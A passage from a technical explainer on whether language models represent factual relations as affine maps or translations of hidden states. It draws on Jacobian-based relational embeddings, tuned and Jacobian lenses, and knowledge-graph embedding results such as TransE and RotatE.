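Hernandez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before each part of a layer processes it and again before the unembedding. Suppose, for example, that F only rescales a vector to length 1, and take two subject states of length 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from the first to the second changes both the input and the output by (−1, 1). Lengthening the vector at (1, 0) does not change the output, so the Jacobian there has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). For the same reason, the Jacobian at (0, 1) has rows (1, 0) and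 (0, 0). Their average has rows (½, 0) and (0, ½), which predicts a change of (−½, ½), half the true change.

A single normalisation produces a ratio of 2 when the two states are at right angles, but only 4/3 when the angle is 60 degrees. Ratios above 4 therefore probably have other causes too, such as repeated normalisation over many layers or the softmax in attention, which can switch quickly from one source to another.

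### The scale factor and the anchor

To correct the slope, Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a number β, so that the full approximation became

o ≈ βWs + b.

They used one value of β for all relations in a given network. In GPT-J, mean faithfulness over the relations was 0.17 at β = 0, where the map returns the same vector b for every subject. It was 0.43 at β = 1, the uncorrected Taylor approximation, and 0.59 at β = 2.25. The exact value matters little, since faithfulness was also 0.59 at β = 2 and still 0.52 at β = 5. They chose 2.25 because faithfulness at that value agreed best across relations with the score from their editing test.

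A decomposition by Rohweder and colleagues shows why a larger β helps. They also multiply the Jacobians inside b by β, and the map then becomes

mean of F(sᵢ) + β · mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)].

The left part is the average object state of the reference subjects, which Rohweder and colleagues call the anchor. It is the same for every subject. The right part describes how the difference between s and the reference subjects changes the output, and β multiplies only this part.

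In the vocabulary of two instruments, let the anchor be (3, 1), so that "trumpet" leads "tuba" by two points because most of the reference musicians play the trumpet. For a tuba player, let the subject's part be (−0.5, 0.5). With β = 1 the sum is (2.5, 1.5), and the map wrongly gives "trumpet" because the subject's part points in the right direction but is too short to overcome the anchor. With β = 3 the sum is (1.5, 2.5), and the map gives "tuba".

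Hernandez and colleagues use a slightly different version, which leaves b unscaled. Their map equals the one above plus (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ. That extra vector is the same for every subject, so it shifts all the predictions together without changing the distances between them.

Rohweder and colleagues measured the two parts in OLMo-3-7B, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. With β = 3, the full map gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, and the constant vector alone gave it for none. Even after the scaling, the vector βWs was about 0.8 times as long as the constant vector for these countries, and only 0.4 to 0.6 times as long for relations about athletes. Although the constant vector is longer, it is the same for every country, so it cannot by itself give each one a different answer.

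Changing β cannot correct a W that points in the wrong direction. When tested on currencies, the map for OLMo-3-7B gave the right currency for one of ten countries at β = 3 and for none at β = 5 or β = 10.

The best β also depends on the data. For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25, but *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* reports an optimum of 7 on a set of word pairs that includes plurals and other word forms. Rohweder and colleagues choose β separately for each relation, using the same subjects that they then score, so their faithfulness figures are somewhat optimistic. The Jacobian gives the directions in W without any fitting, but β, which sets the size of the effect, is a free parameter. Scaling W by β raises mean faithfulness in GPT-J from 0.43 to 0.59.

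### Choosing the layer

The layer at which to read s is a second free choice, and Hernandez and colleagues made it separately for each relation. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map in GPT-J was faithful when s was read at layers 7 through 17, but faithfulness collapsed at later layers. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers of OLMo-3-7B, and layer 17, about halfway through the network, was the best for 15 of 28 relations.

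Very early layers fail because the network has not yet built up its facts about the subject at the subject's last token. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later collapse happens because the network switches from collecting information about the current word to discarding it and predicting the next one. To test this, they removed the words that express the relation, leaving prompts such as "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". Faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers.

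That result fits their hypothesis, but the experiment does not distinguish their hypothesis from a simpler explanation. In an ordinary prompt, attention must carry information from the subject to the last token. Once it has done so, changing the subject's vector no longer changes o. After the final layer no attention remains, so the Jacobian is exactly zero. When the answer directly follows the subject, the model predicts it from the subject's last token, so attention does not need to carry the information to another position.

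### One matrix for all subjects or one for each

Rohweder and colleagues call the part of the map that β scales "subject-dependent". The term refers to the output Ws, which differs between Miles Davis and Carol Jantsch because their subject states differ. The affine model uses the same matrix W for every subject, whereas the network's true Jacobian changes from one subject to the next.

Without the requirement that the matrix be shared, the claim would be empty. For any function F and any subject state s other than zero, the matrix

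A(s) = F(s)sᵀ / |s|²

satisfies A(s)s = F(s) exactly. Take the musician from the previous section with subject state (1, 2) and object state (4, 1). The formula gives a matrix with rows (0.8, 1.6) and (0.2, 0.4), which sends (1, 2) to (4, 1). Applied to the musician with subject state (0, 5), the same matrix gives (8, 2), whereas the object state is (4, 3), and the formula would supply a new matrix to fix that. Exact linearity at a single input is available for every function, including the least linear ones.

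In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) builds a more informative version of such a matrix from the network's own operations. Most of these operations have the form A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input. Normalisation divides x by a measure of its size. The common activation function Swish multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Attention adds up vectors with weights that a softmax computes from the input.

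Golden ran a network on a prompt, froze all these factors at the values they took, and computed the Jacobian of what remained, which gave one matrix for each token of the prompt. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the products reproduces the final activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This works in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters. The sum needs no added vector b, because the linear layers in these models have none. Without the freezing, the Jacobian does not reproduce the output this way.

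The frozen factors are specific to that one prompt. Golden reports that the matrices are extremely different even a short distance away from the input, so they must be recomputed for every sequence. In networks with ReLU activation and no attention, the same matrix can hold across a whole region of inputs. For "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", Golden's method would give two sets of matrices, each exact, but this does not show whether one matrix could serve both countries. Golden does not claim that it could. Hernandez and colleagues test this by fitting W on eight subjects and applying it to others.

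Golden did reuse matrices in one small experiment. He computed the matrices up to a middle layer for the words "The Golden Gate", which the network completes with "Bridge". He then applied them to the vectors of a new phrase, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the network's activation. Qwen 3 8B went on to write about the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices thus reproduced the original phrase's answer on a new input, whereas a relation's matrix must give different answers for different subjects.

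### Checking the map by running it backwards

To check that the later layers use the directions in s that W reads, Hernandez and colleagues edited the state for Miles Davis so that the network would give Cat Stevens's answer, "guitar". The edit follows from the affine model, under which two subject states s and s′ with object states o and o′ satisfy

o′ − o = W(s′ − s),

because b cancels. Solving for the change in the subject state gives

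Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The causality score is the share of edits after which the network gives the new answer.

The full inverse of W amplifies small errors too much to be useful for editing. W turns each of a set of input directions into an output direction and scales it by a factor called a singular value, and the inverse divides by these factors. If one singular value is 10 and another is 0.01, an error of 0.1 along the weak direction becomes an error of 10 in the edit, far larger than the rest of the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the strongest directions. The causality score rose as they kept more directions, up to about 256 of the 4,096, and then fell. Faithfulness stayed level beyond that point, so the weaker directions also contribute little to the map's predictions.

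An edit could succeed simply because it writes "guitar" directly into the vector at "Davis" and the network copies it out. To rule this out, Hernandez and colleagues tried replacing s with either the unembedding vector for "guitar" or the object state o′. They also inserted the whole subject state s′ from Cat Stevens, as an upper bound on what any edit of this kind could achieve. Across layers, the edits computed from W gave results close to those of inserting s′ and different from those of the two direct replacements.

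The mean causality score in GPT-J was 0.81, compared with a mean faithfulness of 0.59, and causality was higher for almost every relation. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that the approximation is strong enough to support edits even where it does not capture the whole computation. The causality test is also easier to pass, because errors in b don't affect it and an edit only has to push the state far enough in roughly the right direction. With the scale factor included, the formula becomes Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)/β, but they left β out because larger edits worked better. Their edits in GPT-J are therefore 2.25 times as large as the fitted map implies. The scores are good evidence that the later layers respond to the directions in W, but weaker evidence that W has the right slope along them.

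As the layers get deeper, the edits fail before the map stops being faithful. By then, information about Miles Davis has already spread to later positions. Inserting the whole state s′ fails at similar layers, so the failure comes from editing a single position and is not evidence against W.

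## When an affine map reduces to a translation

The affine map Ws + b reduces to the translation s + b for every input s when W is the identity matrix I. A W estimated from Jacobians will almost never equal I exactly, but a map with a different W can still act as a translation on the subjects of one relation.

### Subjects that differ in only a few directions

Suppose that o = Ws + b holds exactly. An offset c gives the same output as the affine map when s + c = Ws + b, which rearranges to

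(W − I)s = c − b.

The right-hand side does not depend on the subject. One offset therefore works for the whole relation only if (W − I)s is the same for every subject, so that for any two of them

(W − I)(s − s′) = 0.

For the affine map to reduce to a translation, W only has to act as the identity along the directions in which the relation's subjects differ. Its effect on the part they share shifts every output by the same amount, so c can include that shift.

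For example, take subjects at (1, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 2), with b = 0 and a W whose rows are (1, 7) and (0, −3). The outputs are (15, −6), (17, −6) and (18, −6). W is not the identity, but each output is the input plus (14, −8), because the subjects differ only in their first coordinate and W preserves those differences. The same offset fails for a subject at (3, 3), where it gives (17, −5) but W gives (24, −9).

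In practice the condition can hold only approximately. The best offset is the mean of o − s, which here equals b + (W − I)s̄, where s̄ is the average subject state. Subtracting the offset's output from the true one leaves an error of

(W − I)(s − s̄).

A small difference between W and I along a direction in which the subjects vary widely can cause more error than a large difference along a direction in which they barely vary. Comparing W with I entry by entry is therefore a poor way to judge whether a relation is a translation.

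### Agreement in part of the activation, or only in the answer

A weaker requirement applies to only part of the activation. Let L be a matrix that keeps some directions and discards others, and require Lo = Ls + c. The same steps as before give

L(W − I)(s − s′) = 0.

W may now change the differences between subjects, provided that L discards the changes. Feucht and colleagues found a parallelogram of this type after multiplying activations by a matrix, although theirs connects two words in the same layer. If L = 0, the requirement holds trivially for any W, so L must keep enough information to tell the answers apart. An invertible L discards nothing, so the requirement is as strict as it was without L.

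The network uses o only to compute token scores, so one natural choice for L is the unembedding. In GPT-J this matrix has about 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns. It normally discards no direction, so requiring every token's score to agree is no easier than requiring o itself to agree. Agreement is much easier when only plausible answers are compared. The capitals relation of Hernandez and colleagues has 24 countries, so at most 24 rows of the unembedding matter. W can then change the differences between subjects freely in at least 4,072 of the 4,096 dimensions without affecting the capitals' scores.

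The weakest condition is that the top token agrees. Let u be the unembedding vector of the network's answer, v that of any other token, and e the offset's error from the formula above. The answer leads the other token by (u − v)·o in the network and by

(u − v)·o − (u − v)·e

under the translation. The answer stays on top as long as the error costs it less than its lead. Faithfulness measures exactly this, so a translation can be highly faithful to a network even when W is far from the identity.

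The identity keeps every difference between subjects. The opposite extreme is W = 0, where the map returns b for every subject and so gives them all the same answer. A useful W usually lies between the two, keeping the differences that decide the answer and discarding others.

### Three countries and two continents

An affine map can capture some relations that no constant offset can. For example, suppose the network names a country's continent, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Europe" and (−1, 0) for "Asia", so the sign of the first coordinate decides the answer. Let W have the rows (0, 5) and (0, 0), and let b = 0.

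| Country | Subject state | Object state | Output of W | Output of the best offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Spain | (2, 1) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5/3, 2/3) |
| Japan | (3, −1) | (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) | (8/3, −4/3) |

The matrix multiplies the second coordinate of s by 5 and puts the result in the first coordinate of its output. Its outputs are exact, although it ignores the first coordinate of s, the only one in which France and Spain differ.

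The offset is the mean of the differences o − s, which are (4, −1), (3, −1) and (−8, 1), so it equals (−1/3, −1/3). Adding it to Japan's state gives a score of 8/3 for "Europe" and −8/3 for "Asia". The offset model therefore places Japan in Europe, by a wider margin than it does France or Spain.

No other offset would work. If c₁ is the offset's first coordinate, 1 + c₁ must be positive for France and 3 + c₁ must be negative for Japan, and no number satisfies both. Applying a projection L first does not make a translation work either. The matrix W − I has the rows (−1, 5) and (0, −1). It sends the difference between Spain and France to (−1, 0), and the difference between Japan and France to (−12, 2). L would have to send both of these vectors to zero, and since they are not parallel, only L = 0 does so.

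### The coordinate problem

The offset fails in this example because the continent appears in the second coordinate of s and the first coordinate of o. One could object that if the network stores the same information in different places at different layers, it might need a matrix just to move that information, whatever the relation.

The objection is serious because it applies to any invertible W. Define new coordinates for the output layer by o* = W⁻¹o. Then o = Ws + b becomes

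o* = s + W⁻¹b,

which is a translation. For instance, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates (1, 2) to (−2, 1). Someone who reads the output as "second coordinate, then minus the first" gets (1, 2) back, and the rotation has disappeared. The contrast between the two models therefore has content only when s and o share coordinates.

However, a change of coordinates cannot turn every affine map into a translation. A translation keeps distinct points distinct, but the continent matrix sends France and Spain to the same point. Requiring several relations to share the new coordinates adds another limit. The state at "France" is the same in "France's capital is" and "France's currency is". If both relations were translations in the shared coordinates, the step from "Paris" to "Tokyo" would equal the step from "euro" to "yen".

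This suggests a fairer version of the translation model:

o = As + b,

with one matrix A for all relations at a given layer and a separate b for each relation. The affine model allows each relation its own matrix. The translation baseline of Hernandez and colleagues is stricter than the fairer version because it fixes A at the identity. It can fail because a relation needs its own matrix, or merely because the two layers use different coordinates.

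The unembedding fixes the coordinates of the final layer, because changing them would alter every score unless the unembedding changed to match. This leaves open how closely the middle layers use the same coordinates. Which linear properties would survive a matching change of parameters is a separate question.

### How far middle and final layers share coordinates

In the residual stream, the final activation at a token is its activation at a middle layer plus the sum of all later updates. Whatever an early layer writes in some direction therefore stays in that direction unless a later layer cancels it. This is a reason to expect the middle and final layers to share coordinates.

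*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of approximating that sum. The logit lens, an earlier method, treats the later updates as zero and applies the unembedding directly to the middle activation. A second version replaces the updates with a learned constant vector, so the map is a translation. The tuned lens also learns a matrix, so its map is affine. Each tuned lens connects two layers at the same token and has to work for all text, so its matrix resembles the shared A more than a relation's W.

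The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured certain tokens. By a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with only 0.0068 bits between Pythia models of 160 million and 12 billion parameters. A constant vector can correct this kind of bias, but not a change in how the activations are arranged.

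Belrose and colleagues also found evidence of such a change by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the coordinates of an activation vary together across texts. Adding a constant does not alter a covariance matrix, so if two layers differed only by a translation, their matrices would be identical. In Pythia 12B, the matrices became less alike the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. So no single offset connects a middle layer to the last one for text in general. This does not prove that the coordinates change, because new information from later layers would alter the covariance even if the coordinates stayed fixed.

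Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They averaged the Jacobian from each layer to the end of the network over a thousand prompts, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token, this gives the direction in which a small change at that layer raises the token's score most on average. If the average Jacobian were the identity, that direction would be the token's unembedding vector. The cosine similarity between the two was near zero in the first third of the network, rose to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the way through, and approached 1 in the last few layers.

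Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a slower rise in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. The similarity was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Researchers usually read the subject state near the middle of the network, where both models show only partial agreement.

These averages call for some caution, because an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that go into it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points this out and shows the mismatch in four open models. The average also includes each token's effect on later tokens, so it mixes a change of coordinates with the movement of information through attention.

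Interventions avoid part of this difficulty. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by a new country. At the last token, they added the unembedding vector of a different capital, scaled to the activation's length. From layer 7 onwards, this made that capital the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. A vector in the final layer's coordinates can therefore have its intended effect on the output even when added at an early layer, at least if it is large and added at the right token.

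The result was different at the country's own token, where the subject state sits. Zahedi and colleagues removed the component along the old country's direction and added twice as much along a new country's direction. At layer 20, the network gave the new country's capital for 73% of 100 pairs with directions from the average Jacobian, and for 2% with unembedding vectors. So at a country's own token, the later layers respond to a direction quite different from the one the final layer uses to name that country. But for antonyms and English–French translation, swaps with either kind of direction succeeded at most 7% of the time, although replacing the whole activation with the other word's worked in 80% to 88% of cases.

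Studies of single concepts also find that their directions change between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) defines a concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. The directions at the start and end of the range of layers in which a concept takes shape had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the vectors used to steer a model's behaviour also rotate with depth, but that pairs of them rotate together and keep their relation to each other. A rotation shared by all concepts is an invertible change of coordinates, so it would make a relation that only adds an offset look like an affine map.

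The tuned lens is close to a translation in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matrix was effectively the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector. That vector is the same for every input, so it improves the predictions without using anything about the text. Belrose and colleagues start training each matrix at the identity. If Gurnee and colleagues did the same, that may partly explain why the lens resembles a translation.

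Middle layers share coordinates with the final layer only in part, and later layers share more. So when s comes from a middle layer, a poor score for s + b is only weak evidence that the relation needs its own matrix. A good score is stronger evidence for a translation, because it occurs despite the difference in coordinates.

### Why the fitting subjects cannot test an affine map

The comparison has a second problem even if the coordinates match. With d coordinates, an affine map can generally fit up to d + 1 subjects exactly, whether or not the relation is affine. That limit is 4,097 subjects for GPT-J, so eight are far too few to determine W. An offset has only d unknowns, and each subject supplies d equations, so two subjects are enough to test it.

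For eight subjects, the construction is short. Take the seven differences sᵢ − s₁, and assume that none of them is a combination of the others, as is almost always the case in so many dimensions. Choose W so that

W(sᵢ − s₁) = oᵢ − o₁

for each of them, let W send every direction perpendicular to all seven to zero, and set b = o₁ − Ws₁. The map then reproduces all eight object states exactly. Nothing in the construction requires the object states to belong to the right subjects, so it works equally well if someone shuffles the answers. The largest relation that Hernandez and colleagues assembled has 994 examples, so an unrestricted affine map could almost certainly fit any of their 47 relations perfectly.

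The continent example has the same weakness, because it has three subjects in two dimensions. Suppose France and Japan were in Asia and only Spain in Europe. The matrix with rows (10, 10) and (0, 0) and the offset b = (−25, 0) fit those false answers exactly. If a fourth country, South Korea, has the state (4, −1), the original map gives (−5, 0), which is Asia, while the map fitted to the false answers gives (5, 0), which is Europe.

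The construction also suggests why regression on eight subjects did worse than a map built from Jacobians. For a new subject, the fitted map returns

o₁ + a₂(o₂ − o₁) + … + a₈(o₈ − o₁),

where the numbers a₂ to a₈ depend on the new subject's state. The output is always a mixture of the eight object states used for fitting. If those states stand for eight capitals, the mixture is unlikely to make a ninth capital the top token. It can do better on continents, where eight countries may already cover most of the answers.

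A mean Jacobian does not have this limitation, because researchers do not fit it to the object states, though they still choose its scale factor and layer based on the results. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the estimate 24 times with different random sets of eight subjects and measured faithfulness on other subjects. Any comparison with a translation needs the same precaution, because on the subjects used for fitting, the best affine map can never have a larger squared error than the best offset, which is an affine map with W = I.

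## What each model predicts for different kinds of relation

Some relations have a structure that no translation can reproduce. Others have a structure that some affine maps, or even all functions, cannot reproduce. These limits follow from arithmetic, so finding them doesn't require fitting a map. Researchers first worked them out for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object. A knowledge-graph embedding learns a vector for every entity and a rule for every relation, much as Paccanaro and Hinton's method did, and then uses them to predict missing triples.

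Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. In this model, the object's vector should lie close to the subject's vector plus the relation's offset b. They also sorted relations by how many subjects share an object and how many objects a subject has. Their main test set, FB15k, came from the Freebase knowledge graph and had 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. Of these relations, 26.2% were one-to-one, 22.7% one-to-many, 28.3% many-to-one and 22.8% many-to-many.

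In TransE, an entity has the same vector whether it is the subject or the object. Several of the proofs depend on this, but it need not hold in a language model, because s and o come from different layers.

### Subjects that share an answer

Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet. If a translation sent their vectors x and x′ to a single vector for "trumpet", then

x + b = x′ + b, so x = x′,

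and the two musicians would be indistinguishable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, pointed out this consequence for TransE. An affine map needs only W(x − x′) = 0, which holds when W discards whatever distinguishes the two.

The proof is weaker for a language model because its final activations for Davis and Armstrong can differ as long as both give "trumpet" the highest score. A translation then fails only if the differences it preserves between subjects outweigh the differences that determine the answer, as in the continent example. This may be why the offsets of Feucht and colleagues did badly when many subjects shared an answer.

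If an affine map predicts "trumpet" for two musicians, it must also predict "trumpet" for any subject whose representation lies on the line segment between theirs. The score of "trumpet" minus the score of any other token is an affine function of s, so if it is positive at both ends of the segment, it is positive everywhere between them. An unrestricted function could give any answer there. This limit rarely matters when there are a few dozen subjects in thousands of dimensions, because almost none of them will lie between others.

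### Symmetric relations and cycles

Marriage is symmetric: if Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann. As with "opposite", one offset would have to lead both ways:

x + b = y and y + b = x, so 2b = 0.

If adding a constant offset b takes each spouse's vector to the other's, then b is zero and the spouses share one vector. An affine map can use a reflection instead. For example, the matrix that swaps two coordinates sends (1, 3) to (3, 1) and (3, 1) back to (1, 3).

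*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) groups a vector's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle specific to the relation. Applying a symmetric relation twice must return the original vector, so each angle must be 0 or 180 degrees. Sun and colleagues trained RotatE on WN18, a set of links between word senses from the WordNet database, and the angles for "similar to" clustered at those two values.

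The relation "next weekday" is a cycle, like adding 1 in Paccanaro and Hinton's number problem, so a translation can't represent it but a rotation by a seventh of a circle can. Rotations may also describe how some current models represent relations between whole sentences. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) represented changes such as negating a sentence as rotations of the vectors that text-embedding models produce, and found the rotations consistent across seven languages.

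In a language model, the object state for "Tuesday" need not equal the subject state for "Tuesday", so nothing forces seven steps to return to the start. But a similar proof works with two relations. Consider the prompts "Monday comes right before" and "Monday comes right after", and the same prompts for the other six days. The day comes first in both, so they share the same seven subject states. Let n be the unembedding vector of the next day and p that of the previous day. If the offset b is right for "comes right before", then for every day

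n·(s + b) > p·(s + b).

Add up the seven inequalities. Each weekday is the next day exactly once and the previous day exactly once, so the terms with b are equal on both sides and cancel. This leaves

sum of n·s > sum of p·s.

The other prompt requires the opposite inequality, whatever its offset. So no two offsets can get all fourteen answers right. The proof does not assume that the middle and final layers share coordinates, and it still holds if s is replaced by As, with the same matrix A for both relations. Only a separate matrix for each relation avoids the contradiction.

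Although the proof rules out a perfect score, a constant offset can still score well. For example, if a knowledge-graph embedding places the seven days at equal distances along a line, one offset gets every step right except Sunday to Monday.

### Inverses and the order of composition

A translation always has an inverse. If adding b leads from a country to its capital, subtracting b leads back. For an affine map, the way back is

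s = W⁻¹(o − b),

which exists only if W is invertible. A matrix that sends every trumpeter to the same point has no inverse. This is no defect of the matrix, because "Who plays the trumpet?" has many answers and so no function could give them all.

Composition means applying one relation after another. If b and c are the offsets for "mother" and "father", then for a person at x, the mother's father is at x + b + c and the father's mother is at x + c + b. These sums are equal, so the constant-offset model gives both grandparents the same vector. *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) uses this example to show why the order of relations matters.

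Matrices can represent the order in which relations are applied. For example, if one matrix swaps the two coordinates and another doubles the first, then starting from (1, 3), swapping and then doubling gives (6, 1), while doubling and then swapping gives (3, 2). But two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order. RotatE uses only such rotations, so, like TransE, it can't distinguish the two orders. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) gives the example of a parent's spouse, who is usually the other parent, and a spouse's parent, who is an in-law, and argues that modelling the difference takes at least one reflection.

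### Relations with several right answers

A parent may have three children, but a function from s to a single object vector, however complicated, gives only one output for each input, so it cannot return all three. A language model partly avoids this problem because its object state gives every token a score, and several tokens can score highly. Faithfulness, however, depends only on the top-scoring token.

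Knowledge-graph methods often avoid the problem by scoring pairs. Instead of computing the object from the subject, a bilinear model takes both vectors and returns a number,

score(x, y) = x·(My),

with one matrix M for each relation. With M = I, the subject (1, 2) scores 3 with both (3, 0) and (1, 1), so the two objects are equally good answers. The inverse relation needs no matrix inverse either. Exchanging the subject and the object has the same effect as transposing M, which turns its rows into columns.

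Scoring pairs differs less from the affine model than it may seem to. The affine model gives a token with unembedding vector u the score

u·(Ws + b) = u·(Ws) + u·b,

which is a bilinear score plus a constant for each token. A translation gives the same formula with W = I. Bordes and colleagues made a similar observation about TransE. So a relation that a bilinear score captures may also be one that a matrix applied to s captures.

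### Results from knowledge graphs

The arithmetic is about exact fits, but a trained embedding only has to rank the right answer near the top. Researchers test how much the limits matter in practice by hiding one entity of a true triple, ranking all entities, and reporting Hits@10, the share of cases in which the hidden entity ranks in the top ten. The table gives this score on FB15k when the object is hidden.

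| Kind of relation | TransE, original | TransR | TransE, retrained | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 43.7% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| One-to-many | 19.7% | 37.4% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-one | 66.7% | 90.4% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Many-to-many | 50.0% | 72.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% |

*Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, introduced TransR, which multiplies both vectors by a matrix for the relation and then adds an offset. This is the projected translation Lo = Ls + c from the previous section, with a separate L for each relation.

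The original TransE did best at finding the object in many-to-one relations. A translation should merge the subjects that share an object, but this does little harm when the task is to find that object. When the task was to find the subject, the score on these relations fell to 18.2%. The four other methods that Bordes and colleagues tested scored between 6.1% and 19.9% on the same task, so the low score is due more to the difficulty of the task than to a weakness of translation.

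TransR gained most on one-to-one relations, where a translation should suffice. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gain with their own method and suggested that better entity vectors learned from one relation help with the others, because all relations share the same entities. Training mattered more than the form of the rule. When Sun and colleagues retrained TransE with a method that concentrates on the false triples the model scores as most plausible, TransE beat TransR's published scores on every kind of relation.

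The limit on symmetric relations shows more clearly when only first-place answers count. WN18 consists largely of symmetric relations and pairs of inverses. In the results that Sun and colleagues collected, TransE ranked the right answer in the top ten in 94.3% of cases and in the top three in 88.8%, but first in only 11.3%. RotatE ranked it first in 94.4%. TransE probably misses first place because, with b near zero, the entity closest to x + b is the subject itself, and the right answer comes just after it.

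Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, used how often words occur together to predict which relations should need a matrix. "Milk" and "cheese" both appear near words such as "dairy" and "breakfast", so their vectors agree in part. Checking for this partial agreement requires a projection, and therefore a matrix. For a specific thing and its broader category, such as the Yellowstone River and "river", the surrounding words also change in a systematic way, so these relations should need an added vector as well as a matrix.

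Allen and colleagues compared models on a version of the WordNet data without the inverse relations. TransE scored 0.93 on the relation between words with a common derivation, such as "question" and "inquire", but 0.02 on the relation between a word and a broader category. A model with both a matrix and a vector scored 0.97 and 0.28 on the same two relations. Across all relations, TransE scored 0.38 and the second model 0.57. Most of that gap did not come from the matrix, because the second model still scored 0.52 with its matrix fixed at the identity, which makes it a translation with an extra constant for each entity.

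The added vector also mattered. Of the unseen true facts about parts, such as that an aircraft has a cabin, the translation model accepted 24% and the combined model 22%, while two models with only a matrix accepted 5% and 9%. The translation model also accepted many statements that were not in the data. Allen and colleagues estimated from a sample that about 31% of these were true, compared with 73% for the combined model.

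### Family relations in a small transformer

The patterns also matter for the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is the parent of B" often cannot work out that B is the child of A. *Bilinear Relational Structure Fixes Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of rule inside transformers trained on family facts.

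One experiment used 1,000 invented families of ten people, linked by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half the families, the training text left out every fact about fathers and mothers, so a model could work out those facts only from the other relations. The 27 models trained on this text each had 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. They differed in random seed and in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. With weight decay below 1.0, every model did poorly on the missing facts. Above that, some models got almost all of them right and others still failed.

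Kim and colleagues then read the subject and object vectors from each layer and applied three tests. The first added a constant offset, the second used an affine map built from Jacobians averaged over ten subjects, with a scale factor, and the third used a bilinear score with a matrix fitted to the entities of 125 families. They scored all three on 125 other families. Three people in each family could fill any given role, so a method that ignores the subject would be right a third of the time.

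In models that had learned to reverse facts, the bilinear score rose above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while the offset and the affine map stayed near or below a third. In models with the reversal curse, all three did poorly on average. The bilinear matrices also worked on families they were not fitted on, so their success is not just a result of having many parameters.

The offset worked only for husband and wife, and had almost no success on the other six relations. Four of these failures, for father, mother, son and daughter, follow from arithmetic. Each couple has one son and one daughter, so two children share each parent and two parents share each child. An offset can reach the same person from two others only if those two have the same vector. Brother and sister are one-to-one in these families, like husband and wife, so an offset could represent them, but the models did not arrange siblings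 that way.

The affine map's failure also has no arithmetic explanation, since each person has at most one answer for each relation. Using 100 subjects instead of ten did not help. But the comparison does not show that relations in these models are bilinear rather than linear. A bilinear score can be rewritten as

s·(Mo) = (Mᵀs)·o,

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, so the successful method also multiplies the subject's vector by one matrix. It differs from the affine map in two other ways. It compares the result with the object's vector in the same layer, not in the final one, and its matrix comes from about 1.56 million labelled pairs of people for each relation, not from Jacobians. The experiment therefore counts against the Jacobian estimate in these models, and it leaves open whether an affine map fitted directly to the final layer would work.

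The matrices also behaved as the algebra predicts. In layers 6 to 9, the transposed matrix for "husband" found wives, and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" found fathers. When Kim and colleagues edited models to give a woman a different husband, those with the bilinear structure usually updated the related facts about his wife and children, while the others did not. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear score closely predicted this updating (R² = 0.939). This is a correlation, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text have the same structure.

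### What zero error means for word forms

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, proposed a general test. They call a relation linear if two matrices L and R exist such that

Le₁ + Re₂ = 0

for the vectors e₁ and e₂ of every related pair, and for no unrelated pair. A matrix W that maps subjects exactly to objects is the special case L = W and R = −I.

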